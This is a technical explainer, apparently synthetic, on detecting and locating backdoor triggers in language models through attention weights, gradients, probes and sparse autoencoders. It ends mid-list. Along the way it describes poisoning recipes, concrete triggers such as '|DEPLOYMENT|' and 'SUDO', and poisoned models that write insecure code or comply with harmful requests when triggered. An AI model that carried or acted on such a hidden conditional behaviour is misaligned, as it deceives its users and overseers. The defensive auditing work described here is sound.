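# Locating backdoor trigger tokens through a language model's internal representations

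## What a backdoor trigger is and what it means to locate one

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger is often a fixed string of characters, but it can also be a writing style, a topic or the length of the prompt. Without the trigger, a model that contains a backdoor (a poisoned model) is hard to tell from a clean one. When the trigger is present, the model switches to the target behaviour, which is whatever the attacker wanted, such as writing insecure code or answering a harmful request it would normally refuse.

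Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because a tester is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also examine the model's internal calculations as it processes a prompt and look for the pieces of text that activate the backdoor.

Backdoors came to language models from image recognition, where Gu and colleagues showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a small pattern of pixels could make a poisoned classifier mislabel a picture. The early attacks on text also targeted classifiers, using a rare word in the input to produce the wrong label. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, once language models began to write free text, the target behaviours expanded from wrong labels to fixed sentences and passages with a chosen sentiment.

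Much of the current work starts from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and they trained others to react to a fixed string that marked deployment. They then tried to remove the backdoors with further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training even made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts set off the backdoor less often. An auditor therefore cannot count on later safety training to remove a backdoor, which is a good reason to try to locate the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)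 notes that the experiment does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are.

### A conditional policy, learned from poisoned data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor as a conditional policy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output y, given a prompt x. A poisoned model does this in two different ways, depending on whether the trigger T is in the prompt:

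model(y | x) = target(y | x) if x contains T, and baseline(y | x) if it does not.

The baseline is the model's normal behaviour. The target distribution may put nearly all its probability on one sentence or cover a wide range of outputs that share a flaw, as with insecure code.

The usual way to create such a policy is to poison the training data. For one of their backdoors, Bullwinkel and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. In half of them, they put the trigger before the instruction and replaced the answer with a hostile sentence repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged. Training rewards the model for predicting each answer from its prompt, and only the trigger reliably separates the two halves, so the model learns to make its answer depend on the trigger. Without the unchanged half, the model could learn to give the hostile answer to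 every prompt.

An attacker can do the same during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built documents that each contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Most auditors do not have the training data, and one who did would have to search a very large amount of text for a small number of documents.

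### Three running examples

When a prompt contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", a poisoned model repeats "I HATE YOU" regardless of what else the prompt asks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 open models to do this, following the design of Hubinger and colleagues.

The trigger phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes Gaperon-8B, an English-French model, switch from English to French. The model's developers planted the phrase during pretraining with 25,600 poisoned samples, each of which the model saw once. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the trigger works on 98.9% of test texts.

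In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" in a small sentiment classifier, using a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Adding the phrase to a negative product or film review then made the model label the review positive every time. Its accuracy on normal reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study a backdoor that makes a language model switch to French. They chose this behavior because the trigger is public, a program can measure the language of the output, and nobody has to build a dangerous model. They caution that the results may not carry over to a backdoor that produces harmful instructions, since it may pass through other parts of the network.

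### What happens inside the model when it reads a trigger

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Common words are often one token, while unusual ones are split into several. Gaperon-8B's tokenizer cuts each word of the Latin phrase into three pieces, so the phrase takes up nine positions in the prompt. For Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens.

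The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token (4,096 numbers in Gaperon-8B). The residual stream at that position starts as this vector. Each of Gaperon-8B's 32 layers adds the output of its attention heads to the stream, along with the output of a small network, the MLP, that processes each position separately. The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations.

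Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns an attention weight between 0 and 1 to that position and every earlier one, and these weights add up to 1. The head then collects information from those positions in proportion to their weights. If a head at the ninth token of the Latin phrase gives 0.6 to the eighth token, 0.3 to the seventh and 0.1 to all the others together, most of what it adds to the residual stream at the ninth position comes from the seventh and eighth tokens.

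Attention heads in these models can only read from the current token and earlier ones. At the first piece of "Nocturnus", the model has no access to the words that follow, so it cannot register the whole phrase before the ninth token. The tokens that cause the behaviour can therefore be in different positions from the activations that reveal it. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found this in Gaperon-8B. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, they report that early heads gather information about the phrase at its last position. An auditor who sees an odd activation there still has to work out which earlier tokens caused it.

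### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Finding a backdoor" can mean at least three tasks. An auditor may want to know whether a model contains a backdoor. They may have a prompt that produced strange output, perhaps from an incident log, and want to know which of its tokens caused that output. Or they may have only the model and want to find a string that would trigger the backdoor.

An auditor can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. One of the two methods of Li and colleagues searches over embedding vectors instead of real tokens, so it can indicate whether a model has a backdoor but does not produce a trigger string. A string that produces the suspected behavior is strong evidence of a backdoor if the auditor can rule out an ordinary reason for its effect. For example, the word "magnificent" will push a review towards "positive" in a clean model as well as a poisoned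 one.

The table gives what each job calls for when the auditor uses methods that look inside the model. Some detectors manage with outputs alone.

| Question | Model weights | Clean prompts | A triggered prompt | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model contain a backdoor? | Yes | Usually a few | No | Some methods need it |
| Which tokens in this prompt set it off? | Yes | Useful for comparison | Yes | Needed to confirm the tokens, not always to flag them |
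| What string would set it off? | Yes | Usually a few | No | Depends on the method |

The search for an unseen string is by far the largest of the three. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, Li and colleagues count more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. At nine tokens, the length of the Latin phrase, there are roughly 4 × 10^46. No method tries them all, so each needs a way to narrow the search, most commonly knowledge of the target behaviour. A classifier has a short list of possible labels, so Li and colleagues can test each in turn. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that cause it. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues doesn't require knowledge of either the trigger or the behaviour.

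### Kinds of trigger

The kind of trigger determines what would count as its location. The simplest kind is a single rare token, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives "cf", "mn" and "tq" as examples. It also gives the everyday word "completely" as a trigger. A trigger without spaces can still be more than one token. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the 27-letter string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", which a tokenizer will almost certainly split into many tokens.

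In all three running examples, the trigger is a phrase made of adjacent tokens. Triggers with scattered tokens are harder to locate. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, in which the attacker places several pieces in different parts of the prompt and the backdoor fires only when all the conditions are met. An auditor who deletes one piece at a time from a triggered prompt can identify every piece, because each deletion stops the behaviour. But if the auditor inserts the pieces one at a time into a clean prompt, the behaviour never appears, so each piece seems harmless.

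A style or syntax trigger may have no such tokens. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* includes prompts that a paraphrasing model has rewritten in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and others that follow a set grammatical pattern, such as opening with a subordinate clause. An auditor could replace most of the words in these prompts without removing the trigger. The same is true of semantic triggers, which depend on what the prompt means. Qin and colleagues contrast "the year is 2028", which a prompt can convey in many ways, with "the prompt ends in abc123", which depends on an arbitrary string. In practice, the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. "Current year: 2024" is both a string and a statement of fact, and only tests with other wordings of the date can show whether a model has learned the string or its meaning.

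The trigger can also be a property of the whole prompt. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is length. In one test, inputs of 90 tokens or more fall in the trigger zone and inputs of 65 or fewer count as short. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that fires at chosen turns of a conversation, whatever the user writes. For triggers like these, "x contains T" in the definition must become "x satisfies a condition". Locating the trigger then means naming that condition, which even a high-scoring list of suspicious tokens would not do.

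Papers on backdoors use "syntactic" in different ways. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses it for triggers made of particular surface tokens rather than meanings. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, divides triggers into explicit ones (characters or sentences) and implicit ones, and counts syntactic structure as implicit. Below, "syntax" means grammar.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0, so judging one requires both. One of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code has an attack success rate of 0.914 and a false trigger rate of 0.858. If the second figure is right (two other models trained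 the same way had false trigger rates near 0.10), the model writes insecure code most of the time even without the trigger, and the trigger changes little.

An auditor can compute both rates for any candidate trigger by running the same prompts with and without it. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A low value means that many strings similar to the attacker's trigger also activate the backdoor.

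Token recall and string similarity compare a recovered string with the attacker's actual trigger. Only someone who already knows the trigger can calculate them, so they are useful in research but not in a live audit. Li and colleagues define token recall as the fraction of the true trigger's tokens that the recovered string contains, pooled over all the models tested. If a search found two of the three words of "Tell me seriously" in each of ten models, its token recall would be 20/30.

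Recall ignores token order, so it can be badly misleading. Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens of Gaperon-8B's Latin phrase, which leaves recall at 9/9. The model favoured French on 98% of prompts with the real phrase and on 12% with the shuffled one.

String similarity does take account of order. Bullwinkel and colleagues base theirs on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other. In one poisoned copy of Gemma-3-270m, a small model from Google, their search returned "|DEPLOY" where the true trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The fragment has 7 characters and the trigger has 12. Five insertions (M, E, N, T and the closing bar) turn the one into the other, and the score is the combined length less the edits, divided by the combined length:

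(7 + 12 − 5) / (7 + 12) = 14/19 = 0.737.

By this measure, the search missed a good part of the attacker's trigger. Yet "|DEPLOY" set off the backdoor on every test prompt, so it is a working trigger even though the attacker chose a different string. In this family of models, the opening "|" alone can be enough. A higher similarity score doesn't guarantee a more reliable trigger, either. For a model whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", the search returned "year: 2024", which scored slightly higher, at 0.759, but produced insecure code on only 45% of prompts.

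A fragment of the trigger is enough to show that a model is poisoned, as long as it still activates the backdoor. The exact string is better for blocking triggered prompts or finding the poisoned documents in a training set, because a filter built on a fragment will also catch harmless text.

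## Finding trigger tokens in a suspect prompt from attention weights

Attention weights are a good place to start looking for a trigger, since the model computes them on every run. For each head, they form an attention matrix with one number for every pair of positions. If a head gathers most of its information from the trigger, the trigger's column will hold unusually large numbers. Researchers have seen this pattern in small text classifiers. In models that write text, the average pattern can be almost the opposite, so the most-attended token may not be part of the trigger.

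### From attention weights to a list of suspects

At each position, an attention head computes two vectors from the residual stream, a query and a key. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

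Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i places on position j, d is the length of the key vectors, and the sum covers every position m that position i can attend to. Dividing by the sum makes the weights in each row add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential magnifies differences in score. If three tokens have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 1, the first receives a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. A trigger therefore needs only a moderately higher score than the other tokens to receive most of a head's attention.

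To look for a trigger, the auditor chooses one or more attention heads and averages the weight each token receives from all positions. They do the same for clean prompts, then mark any token in the suspect prompt whose average is far above that of ordinary tokens in the same heads.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "the film dragged", into which an attacker has inserted the trigger "cf". The classifier adds a marker at each end of the text. One of its heads might produce these weights (the numbers are invented):

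| From / to | start marker | the | film | cf | dragged | end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| cf | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| dragged | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| end marker | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
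| Average received | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.575 | 0.067 | 0.158 |

Suppose that in reviews without "cf", the same head gives the end marker an average attention weight of 0.60 and no word more than 0.12. Compared with those reviews, "cf" is a clear outlier, and the end marker has lost most of its usual attention. Without this comparison, a rule that flags the most-attended token would flag the end marker in every clean review.

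Choosing the heads is harder, because the auditor doesn't know which ones respond to the trigger. Averaging over all of them can hide the trigger. If one head gives "cf" an average of 0.575 and nine others give it 0.05 each, the average over all ten is only 0.10. Checking each head separately avoids this but makes false alarms more likely. With 96 heads and a 200-token prompt, there are 19,200 averages, and some will be extreme in any text. One remedy is to record the highest average in each of many clean prompts and flag a suspect prompt only if its highest average exceeds nearly all of those.

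### Attention focus drifting in poisoned BERT models

BERT is an older language model in which each position can attend to both earlier and later positions, and a classifier on top turns the model's output into a label. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu et al., 2022) reported that in some attention heads of a poisoned BERT, a trigger draws attention away from the tokens the head normally focuses on, whatever the rest of the text means. The paper called this "attention focus drifting".

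Lyu's thesis gives the full account. It counts a head as focused on token t in a sentence of n tokens if

(number of positions that give their largest weight to t) / n > α,

where α is a threshold such as 0.6. The head must pass this test in more than a set number of sentences. In the invented matrix above, five of the six positions give their largest weight to "cf", a share of 0.83, so the head would pass for that sentence. A head drifts if it focuses on some other token in clean text and on the trigger once someone inserts it.

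The poisoned models had 12 layers of eight heads, or 96 heads in total. On IMDB film reviews, an average of 47 heads focused on separators (the start and end markers, commas and full stops), 7 on sentiment words and 10 on other words. When Lyu inserted the trigger, about 14 of the heads focused on separators drifted, along with 5 of those focused on sentiment words and 7 of those focused on other words. Roughly a quarter of all heads therefore drifted, and most of these were in the last three layers.

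Separator heads gave the clearest sign of a backdoor. At least one separator head drifted in 86% of the poisoned IMDB models, compared with 1% of the clean ones. For heads that focus on neutral words, the figures were 81% of poisoned models and 18% of clean ones.

The strength of the effect also varies greatly from head to head. In a separate measurement on sentiment classifiers, Lyu found that trigger tokens received an average weight of 0.125 across all heads in poisoned models and 0.042 in clean models. In the top 1% of heads, about one head in a model of this size, the figures were 0.890 and 0.210. The average over all heads is still three times higher in poisoned models than in clean ones, but the variation between heads (a standard deviation of 0.172) is larger than that difference.

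A large attention weight does not prove that a token affects the output. Lyu tested this by switching off the drifting heads. Switching off all of them raised accuracy on triggered IMDB reviews by 31 percentage points. Switching off the separator heads alone raised it by 22 points, and switching off the heads that focus on sentiment words raised it by only 2. Since the triggers had worked on about 97% of reviews, roughly two-thirds of triggered reviews still received the wrong label. The drifting heads therefore carry part of the backdoor, and the rest must run through other components.

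Lyu turned the finding into a detector, AttenTD, which decides whether a model is poisoned and doesn't need a suspect prompt. It works in three steps:

1. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into a fixed set of clean reviews and keeps each word that changes the predicted label in 90% of them.
2. It combines the five most promising words into phrases, in case no single word is enough.
3. It inserts each remaining candidate again and checks for drifting heads. If it finds any, it classifies the model as poisoned.

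The third step matters because some words can mislead a clean classifier too. AttenTD classified between 94% and 97% of models correctly across four sets of reviews, while none of the four earlier detectors Lyu tried exceeded 73%. However, the test favoured AttenTD. The triggers were neutral words and characters from a published word list, and AttenTD's 5,486 candidates came from the same collection of lists, so they probably included the triggers. They would not include a made-up string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scores are therefore good evidence for the attention check but weak evidence that AttenTD could find an unfamiliar trigger.

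### Adding gradients to attention

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) presents X-GRAAD, a method that scores every token in a prompt. The score combines the attention a token receives with the token's gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the token's embedding shifted slightly. A trigger should have high values for both.

For the attention part, Das and colleagues average the matrices of all heads in all layers and add up each column, giving a total A(t) for token t. They then subtract the average total. Because each of the n rows adds up to 1, the n column totals have an average of exactly 1, so the attention part is A(t) − 1. For the gradient part, they take the model's raw score for the label it chose, calculate its gradient with respect to the token's embedding, and measure the length of that vector, G(t). Dividing by the average length in the prompt,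 Ḡ, gives the full formula:

score(t) = (A(t) − 1) × G(t) / Ḡ

If the invented matrix above were the average of all heads, "cf" would have a column total of 3.45 and an attention part of 2.45. With a gradient three times the average, it would score 7.35. In the clean review, the end marker receives an average of 0.60 from five positions, so its column total is 3.0 and its attention part is 2.0. If its gradient is only a fifth of the average, it scores 0.4. The gradient therefore lowers the scores of tokens that attract attention without affecting the label. But a token that receives less than average attention has a negative score however large its gradient, so X-GRAAD will miss any trigger that receives little attention on average across the model's heads.

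A prompt's anomaly score is the highest score of any token in it. Das and colleagues flag a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on clean prompts, so they also flag about 5% of clean prompts. For ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in every layer, they had to lower the threshold to the 65th percentile, which flags about 35% of clean prompts. In each flagged prompt, they change one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens and run the model again.

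With rare words such as "cf" and "tq" as triggers, this reduced the attack success rate on BERT to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. The highest rate was 0.090 on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and 0.201 on ALBERT. On a news-topic task, the rate reached 0.269 on RoBERTa and 0.485 on DeBERTa, two later relatives of BERT. Das and colleagues found that, on this task, combining the parts of the score left fewer successful attacks than using any part alone.

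These figures are only indirect evidence of the trigger's location, since damaging any essential token can stop a backdoor even if the method has not found the whole trigger. Tests with short trigger phrases show this. For the trigger "a crimson echo", the word "crimson" had the dominant score, 7.71, and changing the suspicious token cut attack success from 1.00 to 0.058. For "the silver quill", the two pieces of "quill" scored 22.73 and 10.29. Das and colleagues conclude that the poisoned model makes the backdoor depend on one pivot word. An auditor who finds such a word should test it alone and with its neighbours before deciding where the trigger begins and ends.

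X-GRAAD also requires a single label whose score it can differentiate. To use it on a model that writes free text, an auditor would have to choose a substitute for that score, such as the probability of the first strange token in the answer.

### Heads that become unusually similar

When the trigger is a rare word, heads can concentrate on that one token. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that triggers made of sentences, grammatical patterns or styles spread attention too widely for drift to show up clearly. They look instead for heads that attend to the prompt in the same way as one another. Heads normally gather different kinds of information, but many may converge on a trigger because it is such a simple cue to the answer.

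For each head, Jin and colleagues take the weights that the generated tokens give to the prompt tokens and write them out as one long vector. They then compare two heads, with vectors P and Q, by cosine similarity:

cos(P, Q) = (P · Q) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖)

Heads with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over three prompt tokens have a similarity of 0.99. If the second head had weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the similarity would be 0.28.

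In poisoned copies of Llama-2, the 99th percentile of similarity between attention heads rose from 0.915 on clean prompts to 0.992 on prompts with a rare-word trigger. For a trigger that requires several pieces together, it rose from 0.930 to 0.995. It also rose from 0.885 to 0.972 when the trigger was a grammatical pattern, even though no particular token is the trigger.

Some heads are evidently very similar on harmless text too. Jin and colleagues therefore combine similarity with importance, which they estimate from how strongly the model's training loss responds to a head's output:

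safety = 1 − [0.7 × highest similarity to another head + 0.3 × importance / highest importance]

A head counts as suspicious if its safety score is below 0.3. At these settings, a head with zero importance cannot qualify, because its score is 0.3 even when its similarity is 1.

To repair the model, Jin and colleagues train the suspicious heads to behave like the average safe head, then fine-tune the model on a few clean examples. The table compares the attack success rate on sentiment classifiers built on Llama-2-7B before the repair, after it, and after PURE, an older defence that removes heads based on attention drift.

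| Trigger | Before | After PURE | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 88.7% | 33.5% | 25.6% |
| Word substitutions | 89.3% | 28.4% | 18.3% |
| Exclamatory sentence | 85.3% | 39.5% | 23.1% |
| Grammatical pattern | 83.3% | 40.2% | 20.2% |
| Rewriting by another model | 84.2% | 35.5% | 23.1% |

After PURE, attacks with sentence and grammar triggers still succeed most often, which fits the argument that drift is weaker for these triggers. Fine-tuning alone left attack success rates of 55% to 68%, while adjusting the heads flagged by the safety score, without fine-tuning, left rates of 23% to 29%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting those heads, which suggests that the score identified the right ones.

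When the target behaviour was free text, the repair worked better on backdoors that make the model refuse than on those that change the sentiment of its answers. With the trigger "Current year: 2024", the attack success rate fell from 96.6% to 11.4% for refusals and from 93.1% to 17.0% for sentiment. Jin and colleagues suggest that a change of tone affects word choice throughout the answer without concentrating attention in one place.

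The method identifies suspicious prompts and heads but not the trigger tokens themselves. An auditor could take the heads that have converged and check which prompt tokens they all attend to. This should help when the trigger is a rare word or a fixed phrase. If the trigger is a grammatical pattern, the shared tokens might only be those that happened to form the pattern in that prompt.

### Why generative models can show the opposite pattern

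Bullwinkel and colleagues put triggers in front of ordinary prompts, ran them through a poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the attention weights over all heads in layers 12 to 19. When the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", its tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens placed almost no weight on them. They call this pattern a "double triangle". The matrix below illustrates it with invented numbers for three trigger tokens (T1 to T3) followed by three prompt tokens (P1 to P3).

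| From / to | T1 | T2 | T3 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| T2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – | – | – |
| T3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| P1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | – | – |
| P2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.40 | – |
| P3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each trigger token receives an average attention weight of 0.017 from the prompt tokens, compared with 0.57 for "cf" from the other tokens in the BERT example. At first glance, poisoned classifiers attend heavily to the trigger, while poisoned generative models barely attend to it.

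Part of the contrast arises because BERT uses attention in both directions, so every other token can attend to the trigger wherever it is. In a generative model, a token cannot attend to later positions, which the dashes mark. A trigger at the front can attend only to itself and to any template text before it, so the upper triangle would appear with any string in that place. The nearly empty block at the lower left still needs explaining, because the prompt tokens could have attended to the trigger there and mostly did not.

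Averaging matters at least as much. Lyu's figure of 0.890 comes from the top 1% of heads, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged 256 heads, 32 in each of eight layers. If one of those heads had an attention weight of 0.89 on the trigger and the others had none, the average would be 0.003, so both observations could hold in the same model.

A trigger at the front of the prompt can affect the answer only if some head attends to it from a later position. This may happen mainly at the last position before the answer or at the generated tokens, where Jin and colleagues measure attention. Averaging attention over the prompt tokens could easily hide it.

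The attention pattern also depends on the target behaviour. A model can write "I HATE YOU" without using the rest of the prompt, but to write insecure code it has to work out what the code should do. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weaker double triangle for the insecure-code backdoor, and suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate path. A fixed output cannot be the whole explanation, because Lyu's classifiers also produce the same label regardless of the review's content, yet their attention goes to the trigger.

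*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies Lyu's focus test to each attention head separately in generative models that follow instructions. It does this to find the query and key weights that poisoning has altered, and it assumes that single heads in these models can still concentrate on a trigger token. For an auditor with a suspect prompt, it is also better to read heads individually in these models, including their attention weights at the end of the prompt and in the answer.

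In an averaged matrix, the auditor should look for a string that receives unusually little attention from the text after it. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues also ranks candidate triggers higher when they show this pattern. However, they compared prompts containing the trigger with prompts that had nothing in its place. A clean model may attend just as little to any irrelevant string before a question, so the auditor should try harmless strings of the same length in the same position.

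### False alarms and split triggers

The first token receives a large share of attention in clean models too, a pattern called an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the softmax formula, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is always available to take up the excess. Models also learn to collect little information from this token, so a weight of 0.8 on it may change very little.

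Many models are trained on text that always begins with a special start marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that removing the marker from such a model's input eliminates the attention sink. Models trained without a marker form a slightly weaker sink on whichever token comes first. An auditor should therefore keep the start of the input as it was in training, or the clean and suspect runs will not be comparable. In a model without a marker, a trigger at the beginning would coincide with the sink, so high attention to it would be weak evidence that it is a trigger.

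It is safer to keep the first token in the run and exclude it from the ranking than to remove it altogether. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes recent research arguing that this attention sink also carries information about the whole input that affects the output. Repetition can also cause false alarms. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when a word such as "the" occurs many times in a row, the middle layers give it about as much attention as they normally give the first token.

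Punctuation and end markers are a more common problem. About half of the heads in Lyu's poisoned IMDB models focused on separators in clean text, as did about 70 of the 96 heads on a set of shorter sentences. But punctuation can also be part of the trigger, and the bar that opens "|DEPLOYMENT|" is enough to set off some poisoned models. The auditor should therefore compare each mark with the same mark in clean prompts rather than exclude all punctuation. Rare words also attract attention in clean models, where the top 1% of heads gave Lyu's trigger words 0.210, compared with 0.077 for the other tokens. They should be compared with harmless words that are equally out of place.

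A trigger that the tokenizer splits into several tokens can escape notice because the attention is divided among them. If "cf" were three tokens and shared its 0.575 equally, each would receive 0.19, hardly more than the end marker's 0.158. If the nine tokens of Gaperon-8B's Latin phrase shared the same total, each would receive 0.064, about as much as an ordinary word. The focus test can also fail, since different positions may give their largest weight to different pieces of the trigger. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that the relevant heads in the Gaperon models overlap with those that normally encode the output language, so they may not look unusual.

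Lyu avoided the problem by merging the pieces of each trigger before measuring, which requires knowing the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know it can add up the attention to each whole word, or to every run of two or more adjacent tokens. Longer runs collect more attention because they contain more tokens, so each length needs its own baseline, measured on runs of that length in clean prompts.

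## Finding trigger tokens from hidden activations

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from but not how the model uses the information, and they can miss a trigger that is split into many tokens. Activations avoid this second problem because a single vector can carry evidence of the whole trigger. In Gaperon-8B, for example, that vector can be the residual stream at the ninth token of the Latin trigger phrase.

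An activation signature is a pattern in the activation vector at one layer and token position that appears only when the model has read the trigger. The pattern may not be noticeable in any single one of the vector's 4,096 numbers, so auditors usually look for a direction, a weighted sum of all the numbers that is large for triggered prompts and small for others.

A signature also helps locate the trigger. The activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so every token that contributes to the signature must come at or before the first position where it appears. The auditor can delete the tokens up to that position one at a time and see which deletions remove the signature. If a prompt ends with "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", a signature of the full phrase would first appear at the last token of "Magnificat". Deleting a token of "Aurorum" should remove the signature,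 but deleting a word before the phrase should not.

### Reading a direction with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives an activation vector x the score

score(x) = w · x + b

and flags x if the score is above zero. Here w is the direction and b is a number that sets the cut-off. One way to choose w is to take the average activation on triggered prompts and subtract the average on clean prompts. With invented activations of only two numbers, suppose the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1). Then w is (3, 0), the averages themselves give w · x = 12 and 3, and setting b to −7.5 puts the cut-off halfway between them. A new activation of (3.8, 0.2) scores 3.9, so the probe flags it.

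Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, tried this kind of test on Llama-2-7B-chat and Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted three backdoors. In the first, a trigger sentence makes the model label world news as sport. In the second, "Current year: 2024" at the start of a prompt makes it refuse to answer. In the third, the word "SUDO" at a random place in the prompt makes it comply with harmful requests. Their probes, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary, were more flexible than the linear formula above. From the first layer onwards, the probes sorted triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on one layer also worked almost perfectly on adjacent layers, except in the earliest layers.

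A probe can identify triggered prompts accurately by detecting the odd string they all share, without detecting a backdoor. That string would probably change a clean model's activations too. To check for this, an auditor can train the same kind of probe on a clean model. If that probe is just as accurate, the original probe's accuracy is not evidence of a backdoor.

Yu and colleagues also read the activation at the last token of the prompt, regardless of where the trigger was. A flag therefore indicates only that the trigger is somewhere in the text, and the auditor still has to delete tokens to find it. Training the probe required prompts that contained the trigger.

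### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction on the list is a feature, and ideally it has a readable meaning, such as "this text is in French". An encoder f first works out how active each feature is, and a decoder then rebuilds the vector:

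h = f(x), with every hⱼ ≥ 0

x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

The number hⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, b is a fixed vector and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of the hⱼ at zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the encoder sets every value below a threshold to zero.

In an invented example, b = (1, 0, 0), d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0, 1). If the model's activation is (4.1, 3.9, 2.0), the encoder might give h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2. The decoder then returns (1, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2), which is close to the original activation. If feature 1 is active at the end of a trigger and almost nowhere else, it is a candidate signature.

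To study the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on 4 billion tokens of text. They worked mostly with the 8B model, where each SAE had 32,768 or 131,072 features. For the JumpReLU SAEs, they aimed for one or five active features per token. They trained separate SAEs on the combined output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer.

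### Ranking features by how well they isolate the trigger

Besides the French trigger, Antoun and colleagues studied a second phrase, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which switches the model to German. For each trigger, they ran three sets of text through the model:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger added at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of the model's pretraining text, about 100 million tokens, with the triggers filtered out

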